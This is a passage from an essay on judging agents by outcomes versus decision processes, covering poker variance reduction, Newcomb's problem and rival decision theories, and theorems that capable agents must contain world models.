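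Burch and colleagues tested AIVAT on a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em between two copies of a program. AIVAT reduced the standard deviation of the result from 26.0 to 8.1 chips per hand, while correcting only for the cards reduced it to 21.3. The number of hands needed for a given precision is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, and (26.0 ÷ 8.1)² is about 10.3, so AIVAT needs about a tenth as many hands.

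The researchers took their value estimates from a much simplified version of the game. In Leduc hold'em, a tiny form of poker that they could solve almost exactly, the standard deviation fell by 99.8% when the opponent played as the estimates assumed, and by 75% when the opponent called or raised at random. Researchers later used this family of methods to evaluate the strong poker programs DeepStack and Pluribus. According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), the technique worked even better for DeepStack than in the original experiments.

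AIVAT has an advantage over the chess ratings based on move quality, which can favour players who make the same mistakes as the judging program. Mistaken estimates in AIVAT make its scores noisier but don't favour any playing style on average, so players can't raise their expected score by adapting to the method.

### How much a lead is worth as evidence

Suppose one of two agents has an edge of 0.1σ, and we initially consider each equally likely to be the better one. If payoffs are normally distributed and agent A is ahead by L standard deviations in total, the odds that A is better are e^(0.1 × L) to 1. The probability that A is better is 52% with a lead of 1 standard deviation, 73% with a lead of 10, and 95% with a lead of 30.

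The number of trials doesn't appear in these odds. More trials make a lead of 30 easier to get by luck, but they also make it easier to get by skill, and the two effects cancel. They cancel only because we assumed we know the size of the edge. If the agents might also be equally good, a lead of 30 after 100 trials is better evidence of a difference than the same lead after 10,000.

Someone who judges by expected payoff can use these odds directly, because the edge is a difference in expected payoff. Someone who judges by process needs more evidence, since an agent can have a higher expected payoff for bad reasons. Both should give little weight to one good result and a lot to a large lead over many trials, and both should ignore the lead once they know for certain which agent is better.

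Someone who judges by the outcome reached has no reason to ignore luck. We know that the two copies of the program at the start of this section are equally skilled, but Yudkowsky's measure gives the copy that got 10 a higher score than the copy that got 0, because it counts luck as much as skill. Similarly, a tournament organizer has to pay the prize to the winner, even if everyone agrees that she was lucky. A backer choosing whom to fund next year wants to know who is likely to win again, so the backer and the organizer could rank the same players differently even if they agreed on every probability in this section.

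## Whether decision theories can be ranked by what their followers earn

Averaging over enough trials removes the effect of luck. But in some problems, where the payoffs depend on somebody's prediction of how the agent will choose, people who agree about every average payoff still disagree about who chose better.

### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the best-known example, Newcomb's problem, in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version in which a predictor is right 99% of the time. An agent faces a transparent box and an opaque box, and can take both or only the opaque one. The transparent box contains $1,000. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The predictor has filled the boxes and left before the agent chooses.

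| | Predictor right (99%) | Predictor wrong (1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes only the opaque box | 1,000,000 | 0 | 990,000 |
| Takes both boxes | 1,000 | 1,001,000 | 11,000 |

For simplicity, we treat each dollar as one unit of utility. Taking only the opaque box, or one-boxing, earns an average of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. Taking both, or two-boxing, earns an average of 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000. The gap isn't due to luck, since a two-boxer earns more than a one-boxer only about 2% of the time in a single round, and even less often over repeated rounds. One-boxers earn more on average as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

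*EDT and the Ostrich* gives the usual short definitions of the two main theories. Evidential decision theory judges an act by how strongly it indicates good outcomes, and causal decision theory judges it by how far it causes them. Both theories maximize expected payoff, but they differ on what the probability of an outcome "given" an act means. An evidential theorist takes one box because the opaque box is 99% likely to be full given that she takes one, and 1% likely given that she takes both. A causal theorist takes both because her choice can no longer change what is in the opaque box. If that box is full with probability q, taking it alone is worth q × 1,000,000 and taking both is worth q × 1,000,000 + 1,000, so taking both is better by 1,000 whatever q is.

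### "Why ain'cha rich?"

In a world full of predictors like the one in Newcomb's problem, most evidential theorists would be millionaires and most causal theorists wouldn't. Evidential theorists can therefore ask causal theorists, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Weatherson (2024) quotes a careful version of this argument by Arif Ahmed and Huw Price in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* They argue that everyone can see in advance that one-boxing brings more on average than two-boxing, so causal decision theory commits its followers to a choice that foreseeably does worse. They conclude that one-boxing is rational.

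Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978) and David Lewis (1981) replied, in effect, that the predictor in Newcomb's problem had reserved the riches for people who would choose irrationally. Agents who take one box and agents who take both usually face different options.

| | Options usually available | Option taken | C-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | 1,000,000 or 1,001,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 bits |
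| Two-boxer | 0 or 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 bit |

The one-boxer takes the worse of its two options but still earns more, because both are excellent and both of the two-boxer's are poor. The two-boxer takes the better of its options, so it gets the maximum on levin's C-score, which depends only on the options available at the time, and the one-boxer gets zero.

On this view, the agents are like the two taco-seekers, one in Berkeley and the other in the desert. We tested that pair by swapping their places, but here the result depends on when we swap them. If we swap the agents after the predictor has filled the boxes, the two-boxer usually gets 1,001,000 and the one-boxer nothing. If we swap them before the predictor studies them, each usually finds the same options as before, and the one-boxer again gets rich. The two sides disagree about whether an agent's options are part of its circumstances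 when they depend on how it chooses.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a predictor could reward a bad theory. In their example, a predictor pays only people who follow the rule of taking whichever act comes first in the alphabet, and their wealth wouldn't show that the rule was any good. But we can dismiss their wealth as evidence only because we already know that the rule does badly elsewhere. If somebody offers a new theory that recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, objecting that the problem rewards irrationality assumes that one-boxing is irrational, which is the point in dispute.

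### The same averages in another problem

Causal theorists have independent evidence against evidential decision theory. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer, which 1% of other people get. Smoking itself doesn't cause cancer. Smoking is worth 1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth 1,000,000.

Suppose everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. Smokers then average 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000, and non-smokers average 990,000, the same averages as in Newcomb's problem. But a smoker who quit would lose 1,000 and gain nothing, because quitting doesn't remove the lesion.

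The simplest form of evidential decision theory nevertheless recommends not smoking, because not smoking is evidence that the agent doesn't have the lesion. Some versions of the theory avoid this conclusion, but they also recommend two-boxing. Causal theorists argue that one-boxing is the same mistake as not smoking, an attempt to get good news about something the agent can't change.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the analogy fails, because the predictor uses a model of how the agent decides and the lesion doesn't. Their proposal, functional decision theory, treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function and recommends the output that would have the best results. If the agent's function had a different output, an accurate model of it would too, but the lesion would be unaffected. A follower of this theory therefore takes one box and smokes, and does as well in each problem as a follower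 of the better of the other two theories.

### Testing decision theories like medicines

In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Preston Greene (2018) also rejects the evidential theorist's claim that her greater wealth vindicates her theory. Greene points out that she loses this advantage if both boxes are transparent. Once she can see the million, leaving the $1,000 would tell her nothing more about whether it is there, so she takes both boxes. The predictor foresees this, so she usually finds the million missing. Someone who would leave the $1,000 even when the million is visible usually gets rich, and could use the same argument from wealth against both causal and evidential theorists.

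Greene concludes that we should test how well a theory's success generalizes. He compares decision theorists to pharmaceutical researchers, who vary the treatment and hold everything else constant. We start from what the agent believes about the problem, imagine a situation where those beliefs are accurate, and calculate the average results. But we first have to decide whether the treatment is the act or the decision theory.

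| How we compare the choices | Newcomb's problem: gain from taking one box, not two | Smoking lesion: gain from not smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Let people choose and average their payoffs | +979,000 | +979,000 |
| Assign the act when the box or lesion is already there | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Assign the decision theory before the prediction is made or the lesion forms | +979,000 | −1,000 |

Causal decision theory corresponds to the middle row. What Greene calls a success-first theory corresponds to the bottom row, which favours one-boxing and smoking because the predictor responds to the theory we assign and the lesion doesn't. This way of judging decision processes is based on outcomes, but it still distinguishes causing wealth from merely being associated with it.

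Greene varies the theory because he thinks rationality shouldn't be a handicap. If agents have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, he thinks those who tend to do best should count as the most rational. He also denies that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, since it pays for predicted one-boxing, whatever the reason behind it. Someone who judges acts by their effects should accept that rational agents end up poorer in this problem.

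Many causal theorists can accept every number in the table. The philosopher Schwarz says it is uncontroversial that you should commit yourself to one-boxing if you can do so before the prediction. But he says this commitment turns your future self into an automaton that carries out your plan. It doesn't follow that an agent who is still free to choose should give up the $1,000.

Even when a causal decision theorist can rewrite its own program, its payoff can depend on when it gets the chance. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider an agent that will play against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Before the copying, a causal theorist would reprogram itself to cooperate, because the copy would then cooperate too. After the copying, it regards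 the copy's choice as independent of its own and has no reason to reprogram itself, so both agents defect and get 1.

Greene's test is also limited when the prediction was made before the agent was born, because the agent's theory couldn't have caused it. Greene says that such a case tests whatever produced the agent, not the agent's rationality. Followers of functional decision theory would still one-box, because their theory doesn't require the link between decision and prediction to be causal.

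Greene finds none of the success-first theories he examines fully satisfactory. Edward McClennen's, for example, tells agents to stick to plans they have already made, which helps only those who hear about the prediction in time to make a plan. Greene also suspects that no theory is the most successful in every suitable problem.

### Fair problems

In some problems, a theory's followers earn less whatever they choose. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to anyone she predicts will follow evidential decision theory. Followers of causal decision theory get nothing, whatever they choose. The mind reader could just as easily pay only them, so we can't learn how to make decisions from these payments.

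Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want to compare theories only on "fair problems", in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. Newcomb's problem qualifies because the predictor pays all predictable one-boxers, whatever their reasons. A problem that pays people for what they would do in some other problem doesn't qualify. Yudkowsky and Soares say they haven't been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which functional decision theory loses to a rival.

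Greene similarly requires that rewards not essentially refer to the agent's decision theory. If a demon killed everyone who followed causal decision theory, he says, this would not count against the theory, just as poisoning every patient who received a flu treatment in a trial would not count against the treatment.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit they don't have an exact definition of fairness. Suppose we copy a follower of functional decision theory and pay $100 to anyone who presses a different button from the copy. The payoff depends only on which button the player presses, so the game seems to meet the informal definition. But the original presses the same button as the copy and gets nothing, while a follower of another theory might win. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing the original's result with what a follower of causal decision theory gets when playing against its own copy, but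 they don't know how to find the corresponding game in general.

This gap matters because the definition determines which problems we use to compare the theories. If we had to exclude every game that functional decision theory loses, its perfect record wouldn't be evidence in its favor. The mind reader's payments should clearly be excluded, and Yudkowsky and Soares think Newcomb's problem clearly belongs, but without a definition we can't check the claim for the problems in between.

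### When evidential theorists are the poor ones

Soares and Fallenstein describe a problem in which evidential decision theorists lose a large sum of money. An agent faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether the scandal has happened and can predict the agent perfectly, may send a message asking for $100 million. The researcher sends it only if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent won't pay.

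An evidential theorist who gets the message pays, because paying would show that there is no scandal. She therefore gets the message 99.6% of the time and loses an average of 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million. Paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal, so an agent who would refuse loses an average of only 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million. A causal theorist refuses, so in this case judging decision theories by their followers' earnings favors causal over evidential decision theory.

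Weatherson turns the argument against evidential decision theory with a game of his own. A fair coin lands, and only the agent sees the result. The agent announces "Up" or "Down", and a demon tries to guess how the coin landed. The demon has predicted, almost perfectly, what the agent would say after heads and after tails.

| Coin | Announcement | Payoff if the demon guesses heads | Payoff if the demon guesses tails |
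|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

Everyone says "Up" after heads. After tails, an evidential theorist assumes that the demon has predicted her choice. If she says "Down", the demon will work out that the coin landed tails, and she will get 44. If she says "Up", the demon will have expected "Up" either way and will guess at random, so she will get 34 on average. She therefore says "Down", and the demon always works out how the coin landed. She gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42.

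Dmitri Gallow's version of causal decision theory also gives weight to what the agent would get if the prediction were wrong, and it recommends "Up" after tails. Its followers say "Up" every time, so the demon always has to guess. They average (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) ÷ 4 = 127. Other causal theories make different recommendations here, and Weatherson notes that some match those of evidential decision theory.

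Weatherson doesn't conclude that Gallow's theory is better, since its followers still lose in Newcomb's problem. If we reduce the prize of 400 to 50, they average only 39.5 in Weatherson's own game, less than the evidential theorist's 42, even though neither theory's recommendations change. The theories disagree only about what to say after tails, when the agent can no longer win that prize, so he thinks its size shouldn't decide which theory is right.

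An agent could instead choose a whole policy before seeing the coin, as Soares and Fallenstein recommend. It would always say "Up" if the prize were 400 and would say "Up" only after heads if the prize were 50, so in this game it would never earn less on average than a follower of either theory. Weatherson limits his conclusion to theories that, like evidential decision theory, consider only what can still happen. He leaves open whether functional decision theorists can appeal to their earnings, though he thinks there are other arguments against their theory.

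Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an agent who chooses whole policies will sometimes knowingly take a large loss. In their example, a blackmailer can start a program that will do $1,000,000 of damage unless the victim pays $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay, but she wrongly predicts this for 0.09% of the people who would refuse. Refusers therefore lose $900 on average, while payers lose $1,000. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, even to someone who has already received the threat and will lose $1,000,000 by refusing. Refusing has the higher expected payoff as a policy, but someone who judges the decision by what the victim now knows will call it a terrible choice.

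Ian Wells described a game in which evidential theorists end up poorer than causal theorists because they pay at the first stage to restrict their own choices at the second. Ahmed objected that the two agents don't start out equal, because each knows which theory it will follow later. Weatherson answers that the same is true of Newcomb's problem, where a causal theorist expects an empty box and an evidential theorist expects a full one. If unequal expectations make Wells's comparison unfair, they also make it unfair to criticize causal theorists for earning less in Newcomb's problem.

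### Whether a neutral measure exists

We could compare what each theory's followers earn over a mixture of problems, but the result would again depend on the mixture. If the mixture contained only Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion, evidential theorists would earn more than causal theorists unless the lesion problem were more than 979 times as common as Newcomb's.

Other people may also choose which problems an agent faces based on how it makes decisions. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* considers the reply that someone who favours one-boxing might still follow causal decision theory, because Newcomb's problem costs almost nothing in real life. But if a causal decision theorist would voluntarily lose money to another agent in a similar problem, that agent has a reason to set it up.

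Caspar Oesterheld doubts that there is a neutral way to compare decision theories even on a single problem. Each theory has its own way of calculating the expected payoff of a choice, and its own recommendation always comes out best by that calculation. If a causal theorist thinks the opaque box has an even chance of being full, she calculates 500,000 for one-boxing and 501,000 for two-boxing. An evidential theorist calculates 990,000 and 11,000. We can't decide which calculation measures the quality of the choice without first deciding between the theories.

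Keeping a record of past earnings doesn't avoid the difficulty. Oesterheld's *Doing what has worked well in the past* (2018) shows that an agent that learns by repeating whatever has worked well ends up following evidential decision theory. After many rounds of Newcomb's problem, its records would show average payoffs of about 990,000 for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing. A causal theorist would accept the records but object that they compare rounds in which the opaque box was usually full with rounds in which it was usually empty.

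The lack of a neutral measure matters less to someone who has to choose an agent before the predictor studies it. At that point a causal theorist would also choose a one-boxer, because the choice would cause the predictor to fill the box. The theories disagree again once the predictor has filled the box or left it empty.

In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue more broadly against choosing norms of rationality by asking which ones win. They cite Oesterheld's argument and consider four possible meanings of "winning".

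Performing well might mean never making a series of choices that is certain to leave the agent worse off than an alternative, but very different ways of deciding can meet that condition. It might also mean getting close to the best possible results in the long run. Clifton and DiGiovanni object that this second standard assumes an unlimited number of attempts, while some mistakes are permanent. They work on AI safety, where a catastrophe might prevent any further attempts.

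Winning might also mean having done well so far, but past success predicts future success only if the same causes still operate. Trusting your gut may work for judging character but fail for picking stocks. To know which past cases are relevant, we need beliefs about why the method worked. If we justify those beliefs by their own past success, we again have to ask which past cases are relevant.

Finally, people sometimes reject a theory because its advice seems obviously wrong. Many would say that the agent who pays the researcher $100 million is losing, whatever evidential decision theory recommends. Clifton and DiGiovanni deny that this intuition objectively measures performance. They accept that intuitions about which actions have good consequences can guide our reasoning. But they think that rejecting a theory simply because of what it recommends seems to abandon the idea that we should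 judge actions by their consequences. They conclude that we also need principles that don't rest on performance, such as giving more weight to simpler hypotheses.

A reader objected that "winning" is loose enough to include fitting the evidence and taking good advice, so no separate principles are needed. The reply was that this looseness is the problem, because people who appeal to winning rarely define it precisely.

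Another reader thought the word was useful in Newcomb's problem because it draws attention to the outcomes that can really happen. If the predictor is accurate, a two-boxer almost never finds the opaque box full, so it is misleading to treat $1,001,000 as one of the possible prizes. A causal theorist would agree that two-boxers rarely win that amount, but she would still say that if the opaque box is full, taking only that box costs her $1,000.

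## Whether reliable success requires a good decision process

Whether we judge agents by results or by process would matter less if they could get high payoffs over a wide range of problems only by deciding well. Someone who refuses all bets on principle does well only while every bet is bad, and someone who guesses the combination of a safe will rarely do it twice. As we add more problems, perhaps all agents that succeed without deciding well eventually fall behind, and the two kinds of comparison rank agents the same way.

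### A table with the right action for every case

A lookup table is the usual counterexample. Suppose an agent makes one of ten possible observations at each step and then acts. Someone has already worked out the best action for every sequence of observations and recorded it in a table. The agent finds the row that matches what it has seen so far and takes the action listed there. It gets the highest possible expected payoff without weighing any options.

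The table grows tenfold with each step. At one byte per row, the 10¹⁰ rows needed for the tenth step would fit on a laptop, but the 10²⁰ rows needed for the twentieth would take up 100 million terabytes. *What Environment Properties Select Agents For World-Modeling?*, a forum post, accepts that an infinite table could imitate an agent perfectly, but points out that real machine-learning models have limited memory and training data.

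A rule can be much shorter than the table it replaces. In the coin games, the copier repeats whatever number of heads came up last. A table that did the same would need 3⁹ = 19,683 rows for the tenth round alone, one for each possible sequence of the nine earlier results.

It is hard to fault the table as a way of choosing, since it chooses perfectly given its information and resources. It doesn't deliberate, but somebody else did that beforehand. Even with three steps and two possible actions, the table has 1,110 rows, and someone who filled them in by tossing a coin would get them all right about once in 10³³⁴ attempts. A correct table is therefore overwhelming evidence of a good process somewhere, though perhaps not in the agent that uses it.

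As with Deep Blue and its programmers, we have to decide whose optimization we are measuring. If we only want the payoffs, we have no reason to prefer an agent that plans over one with a complete table. But if a lever that used to open a door now locks it, an agent that has only the table will keep pulling the lever, while the person who built the table can work out a new one.

### The agent structure problem

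Scott Garrabrant asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Dovetail's page *Agent structure problem* describes the idea that it probably does as a "pre-formal conjecture". John Wentworth's version concerns systems that steer distant parts of the world into a small range of states. According to *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, he hopes to prove that such a system very probably contains a model of the world and a search process, but he hasn't done so.

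A virus might be a counterexample, since it can make people all over the world cough without modelling or searching for anything. We could reply that the optimization happened earlier, as it did with the lookup table, but natural selection, which shaped the virus, doesn't plan either.

Altair led a team that worked on the agent structure problem in early 2024. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, he describes agent structure as a combination of a world model that improves with observation, a planner that uses the model to predict the outcomes of various actions, and a representation of the agent's values used to select among those outcomes. He imagines running every possible policy in every environment of some class and discarding the policies that do badly. He then asks how much agent structure the remaining policies must have.

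Lookup tables would survive this test, so Altair suggests also discarding policies with long descriptions. A table is roughly the longest way to describe a given behaviour. A shorter policy that does equally well must exploit some pattern in the right answers, and that pattern gives it a structure. No very short program does well in a complicated world, so Altair wouldn't set the length limit below the length of a policy that really is an agent. Another option is to add environments until they include a situation the table has no row for.

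The class of environments also has to be varied. If it contains only mazes without loops, and success means reaching the end, a policy that follows the left-hand wall always succeeds, even though it has no map or plan. If we also counted steps, an agent that could work out the shortest route would usually do better.

Altair would like a formula for the minimum amount of agent structure a machine-learning model must have, given its size, how long it ran and how well it did. He stresses that this isn't even a conjecture yet, because nobody has defined the quantities in it. He would find a disproof just as exciting as a proof.

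Proving or disproving that reliable success requires agent structure wouldn't fully settle whether it requires a good decision process. For someone trying to leave a loop-free maze who can't remember where he has been, following the wall is an excellent way to choose. Someone judging by process has no reason to mark it down for lacking agent structure.

### Behaving as if one maximized expected utility

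An older argument starts from mistakes that any agent should avoid. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 for each swap she likes. If she starts with A, she pays to exchange it for C, then C for B, then B for A, so she ends up with A again and has lost 3. Such arguments show that if an agent never exposes itself to a sure loss, we can describe its choices as if it maximized expected utility with some probabilities and utilities.

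We can't tell from the description how the agent chooses. With the original utilities in the umbrella example, taking the umbrella maximizes expected utility for anyone who puts the chance of rain above 50%. A walker who takes it from habit behaves the same way as one who has studied the forecast. As Clifton and DiGiovanni point out, an agent can even use ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones and still avoid guaranteed losses.

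With enough choices between gambles, we can pin down the probabilities and utilities that fit an agent. Leonard Savage proved a theorem of this kind. But these probabilities describe the agent and needn't match the world. We can also describe an agent that acts at random as a maximizer, for example by assuming that it values all outcomes equally. Such an agent needs no knowledge. To show that success requires knowledge, we have to start from how well the agent does in its real environment.

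Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued in 1970, with a theorem, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the theorem shows only that a good regulator always responds to the same state in the same way. A regulator that does the same thing in every state also meets that condition.

### Success after the surroundings change

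Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a stronger result in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They consider an agent that makes one decision, which doesn't affect its surroundings. Somebody changes the surroundings and tells the agent how. The change might fix a variable at some value, shift it, or do one or the other with known probabilities.

Suppose that, however the agent's surroundings change, its regret compared with the best policy for the new surroundings never exceeds δ. Richens and Everitt show that, in almost all such problems, we can work out an approximate causal model from the agent's choices and its utility function. The model includes every variable that influences the payoff, and describes which variables affect which others and with what probabilities. It is exact when δ is 0, and for small δ its errors grow at most in proportion to δ.

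The proof relies on finding the point at which a change in the surroundings makes the agent switch actions. Suppose we don't know the chance of rain, p. We do know the walker's utilities of 0, 5 and 10, which imply that she should start taking the umbrella when the chance of rain reaches 50%. We tell her that we will make it rain with probability w and otherwise leave the weather alone. The chance of rain is now w + (1 − w) × p. If she switches at w = 2/7, then 2/7 + 5/7 × p = 1/2, so p must be 0.3.

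If her regret can be as high as 0.5, she may switch at any chance of rain between 45% and 55%. If she switches at w = 2/7, we can then infer only that p is between 0.23 and 0.37.

To see why correlations aren't enough, suppose she also has a barometer. Low air pressure causes both a low reading and rain, so on ordinary days she could do well by taking the umbrella whenever the needle is low. But if we tell her that we pushed the needle down by hand, she should ignore it, and she can do so reliably only if she understands that the needle doesn't cause the rain.

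The theorem requires low regret after a very large set of changes, covering every variable in the environment. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent with low regret after fewer changes must still have some causal knowledge, but less. They also thought they could drop the assumption that the decision doesn't affect the environment, and a follow-up paper cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) does so.

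### Success at many goals

The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues varies the agent's goal instead of its surroundings. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. It can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states don't change over time. A goal is a series of sub-goals, or a choice between several series. For instance, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in ten steps or find an engineer. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest series.

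The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. For n greater than 1, the estimate satisfies:

Error ≤ √(2 × P × (1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1) × (1 − δ)))

| Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest error if P is 0.5 | Largest error if P is 0.01 |
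|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.044 |
| 101 | 0 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| 101 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 10,001 | 0.9 | 0.022 | 0.0044 |

Depth matters more than reliability here. An agent that achieves goals of depth 10,001 at only a tenth of the best possible rate must encode more accurate probabilities than the theorem guarantees for a perfect agent at depth 101. Even a perfect agent at depth 101 could still miss rare events, for example by treating an event with a 1% chance as if it never happened.

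The proof again uses the point at which the agent switches its choice. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with probability 0.7. We ask the agent to pull it ten times and to commit in advance to one of two results: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The chance of more than six openings is 65%, and the chance of more than seven is 38%. A perfect agent therefore commits to "more than r" when r is 6 and to "at most r" when r is 7. Someone who knows only that the agent switched between these two values can infer that the probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 pulls, the range shrinks to between 0.694 and 0.704.

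Richens and colleagues tested a version of this method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals of every depth, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the accuracy of the recovered probabilities. But the agent's average failure rate was low, and the probabilities were still fairly accurate.

The agents in the two theorems need different amounts of knowledge. If two variables always change together, the probabilities of moving between states usually don't show which one causes the other. An agent can pursue any goal in an unchanged environment without knowing which is the cause, but if somebody interferes with one of the variables, it may need to know.

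### What the theorems leave open

The 2025 theorem doesn't cover agents that care only about what happens next. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind needn't encode any of the probabilities, because it only has to know which action is most likely to work. For example, it will choose the better of two levers whether their chances of working are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1.

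The choice of goals also does a lot of the work. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, find the goals in the 2025 proof unnatural, since succeeding at them amounts to knowing the individual probabilities. They instead consider an agent that maximizes a single reward over time, where the reward depends only on the state. If all environments are equally likely beforehand, then learning the best policy gives us this much information about the environment:

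Information = (number of states) × log₂ (number of actions)

With 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits, which is the amount needed to record one action for each state. A short table of actions could therefore hold all the information that success requires, whereas a full description of the environment would consist of 1,900 separate probabilities. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form this information takes inside the agent.

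*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes other assumptions. The agent only needs low regret on average, can choose at random, and might not see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the 2025 theorem in a similar way. Nayebi's tests are bets on what the agent would observe after a series of actions. Suppose an event has a 90% chance after one history and a 10% chance after another, and the agent's memory is the same in both cases. It must bet the same way both times, so it wins half its bets on average, while an agent that remembered the difference would win 90%.

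Nayebi also proves that if two agents do almost perfectly on the same tests, and remember nothing that the tests don't require, they must distinguish the same situations in memory. Of these results, this comes closest to showing that equal success requires equal processes. But it concerns what the agents remember, and they might still use their memories quite differently. The result also depends on the tests, because an agent needn't distinguish two situations if the difference doesn't matter on any test.

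A more basic problem is that, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes, the term "world model" is still ambiguous, and we can view even a policy as implicitly containing one. The 2025 theorem uses the term in this weak sense. If we extended the lookup table to list the right action for each combination of goal and series of observations, it would meet the theorem's conditions as well as any planner, and we could recover the same probabilities from it. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

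The theorem doesn't require the agent to be efficient either. In the proof, the agent has to return to the lever after each pull, but it can take as long as it likes. An agent that takes a roundabout route succeeds as often as one that takes the shortest path. The amount of computing the agent does before each move also makes no difference.

I think these results bring comparing agents by outcome and comparing them by process closer together, but the two can still disagree. An agent that does well enough at enough long-term goals must have learned a lot about how the world works, or whoever built it must have. Two agents that meet this standard can still make decisions in different ways. One might think quickly while the other tries every possibility, or one might plan while the other looks up somebody else's plan.

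### Changing the surroundings on purpose

We can rarely test an agent on every goal or after every possible change, but we can disturb its surroundings and see whether it still reaches its target. Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018) describes, for example, a bottle cap that is very good at keeping water in a bottle, where the water would probably spill without it. A comment on Altair's *Draft* about the optimization toolbox explains that the cap still isn't an optimizer because it no longer keeps the water in if its environment changes. If we make a hole in the side of the bottle, the water leaks out despite the cap, whereas a thirsty person would cover the hole or find another bottle.

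Alex Flint built this idea into his definition of an optimizing system in *The ground of optimization* (2020). Such a system tends to move towards a small set of target states from a much wider range of starting points, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it along the way.

This is an outcome test, since we only check whether the system reaches the target. It is still evidence about the process, because a system that doesn't respond to its conditions is unlikely to succeed in ones that nobody prepared for. Suppose a device either uses a table that covers one in a thousand of the situations we might create, or plans and succeeds in nine out of ten. At first we think there is a 99% chance that it uses the table. If it then succeeds in a situation we picked at random, the chance that it plans rises from 1% to 90%. We would learn much less if the builder had known which situation we would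 pick, because the table could have included it.

It also matters whether we disturb the surroundings or the system itself. Altair's draft notes that flipping a single bit in a computer, such as a minus sign in its utility function, can destroy all its optimization. A chess program with that fault would choose losing moves. This shows only that the bit was an important part of the program, not that the program was a poor optimizer before.

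Altair suggests using such damage to locate an optimizer. His example comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A pattern called a glider gun keeps producing small moving patterns called gliders. We could flip each cell in turn, run the grid for 1,000 steps and count the gliders. If flipping a cell ruins the output, that cell is probably part of the gun. But flipping a cell outside the gun might also ruin the output, by starting a pattern that crashes into the gun.

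Passing a test of this kind doesn't require a decision process. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from almost anywhere on the slopes, and rolls back if we push it, so it fits Flint's definition. To tell the ball apart from a hiker who wants to reach the valley floor, we need a different disturbance, such as a low wall across the slope. The ball stops behind the wall, while the hiker walks around it.
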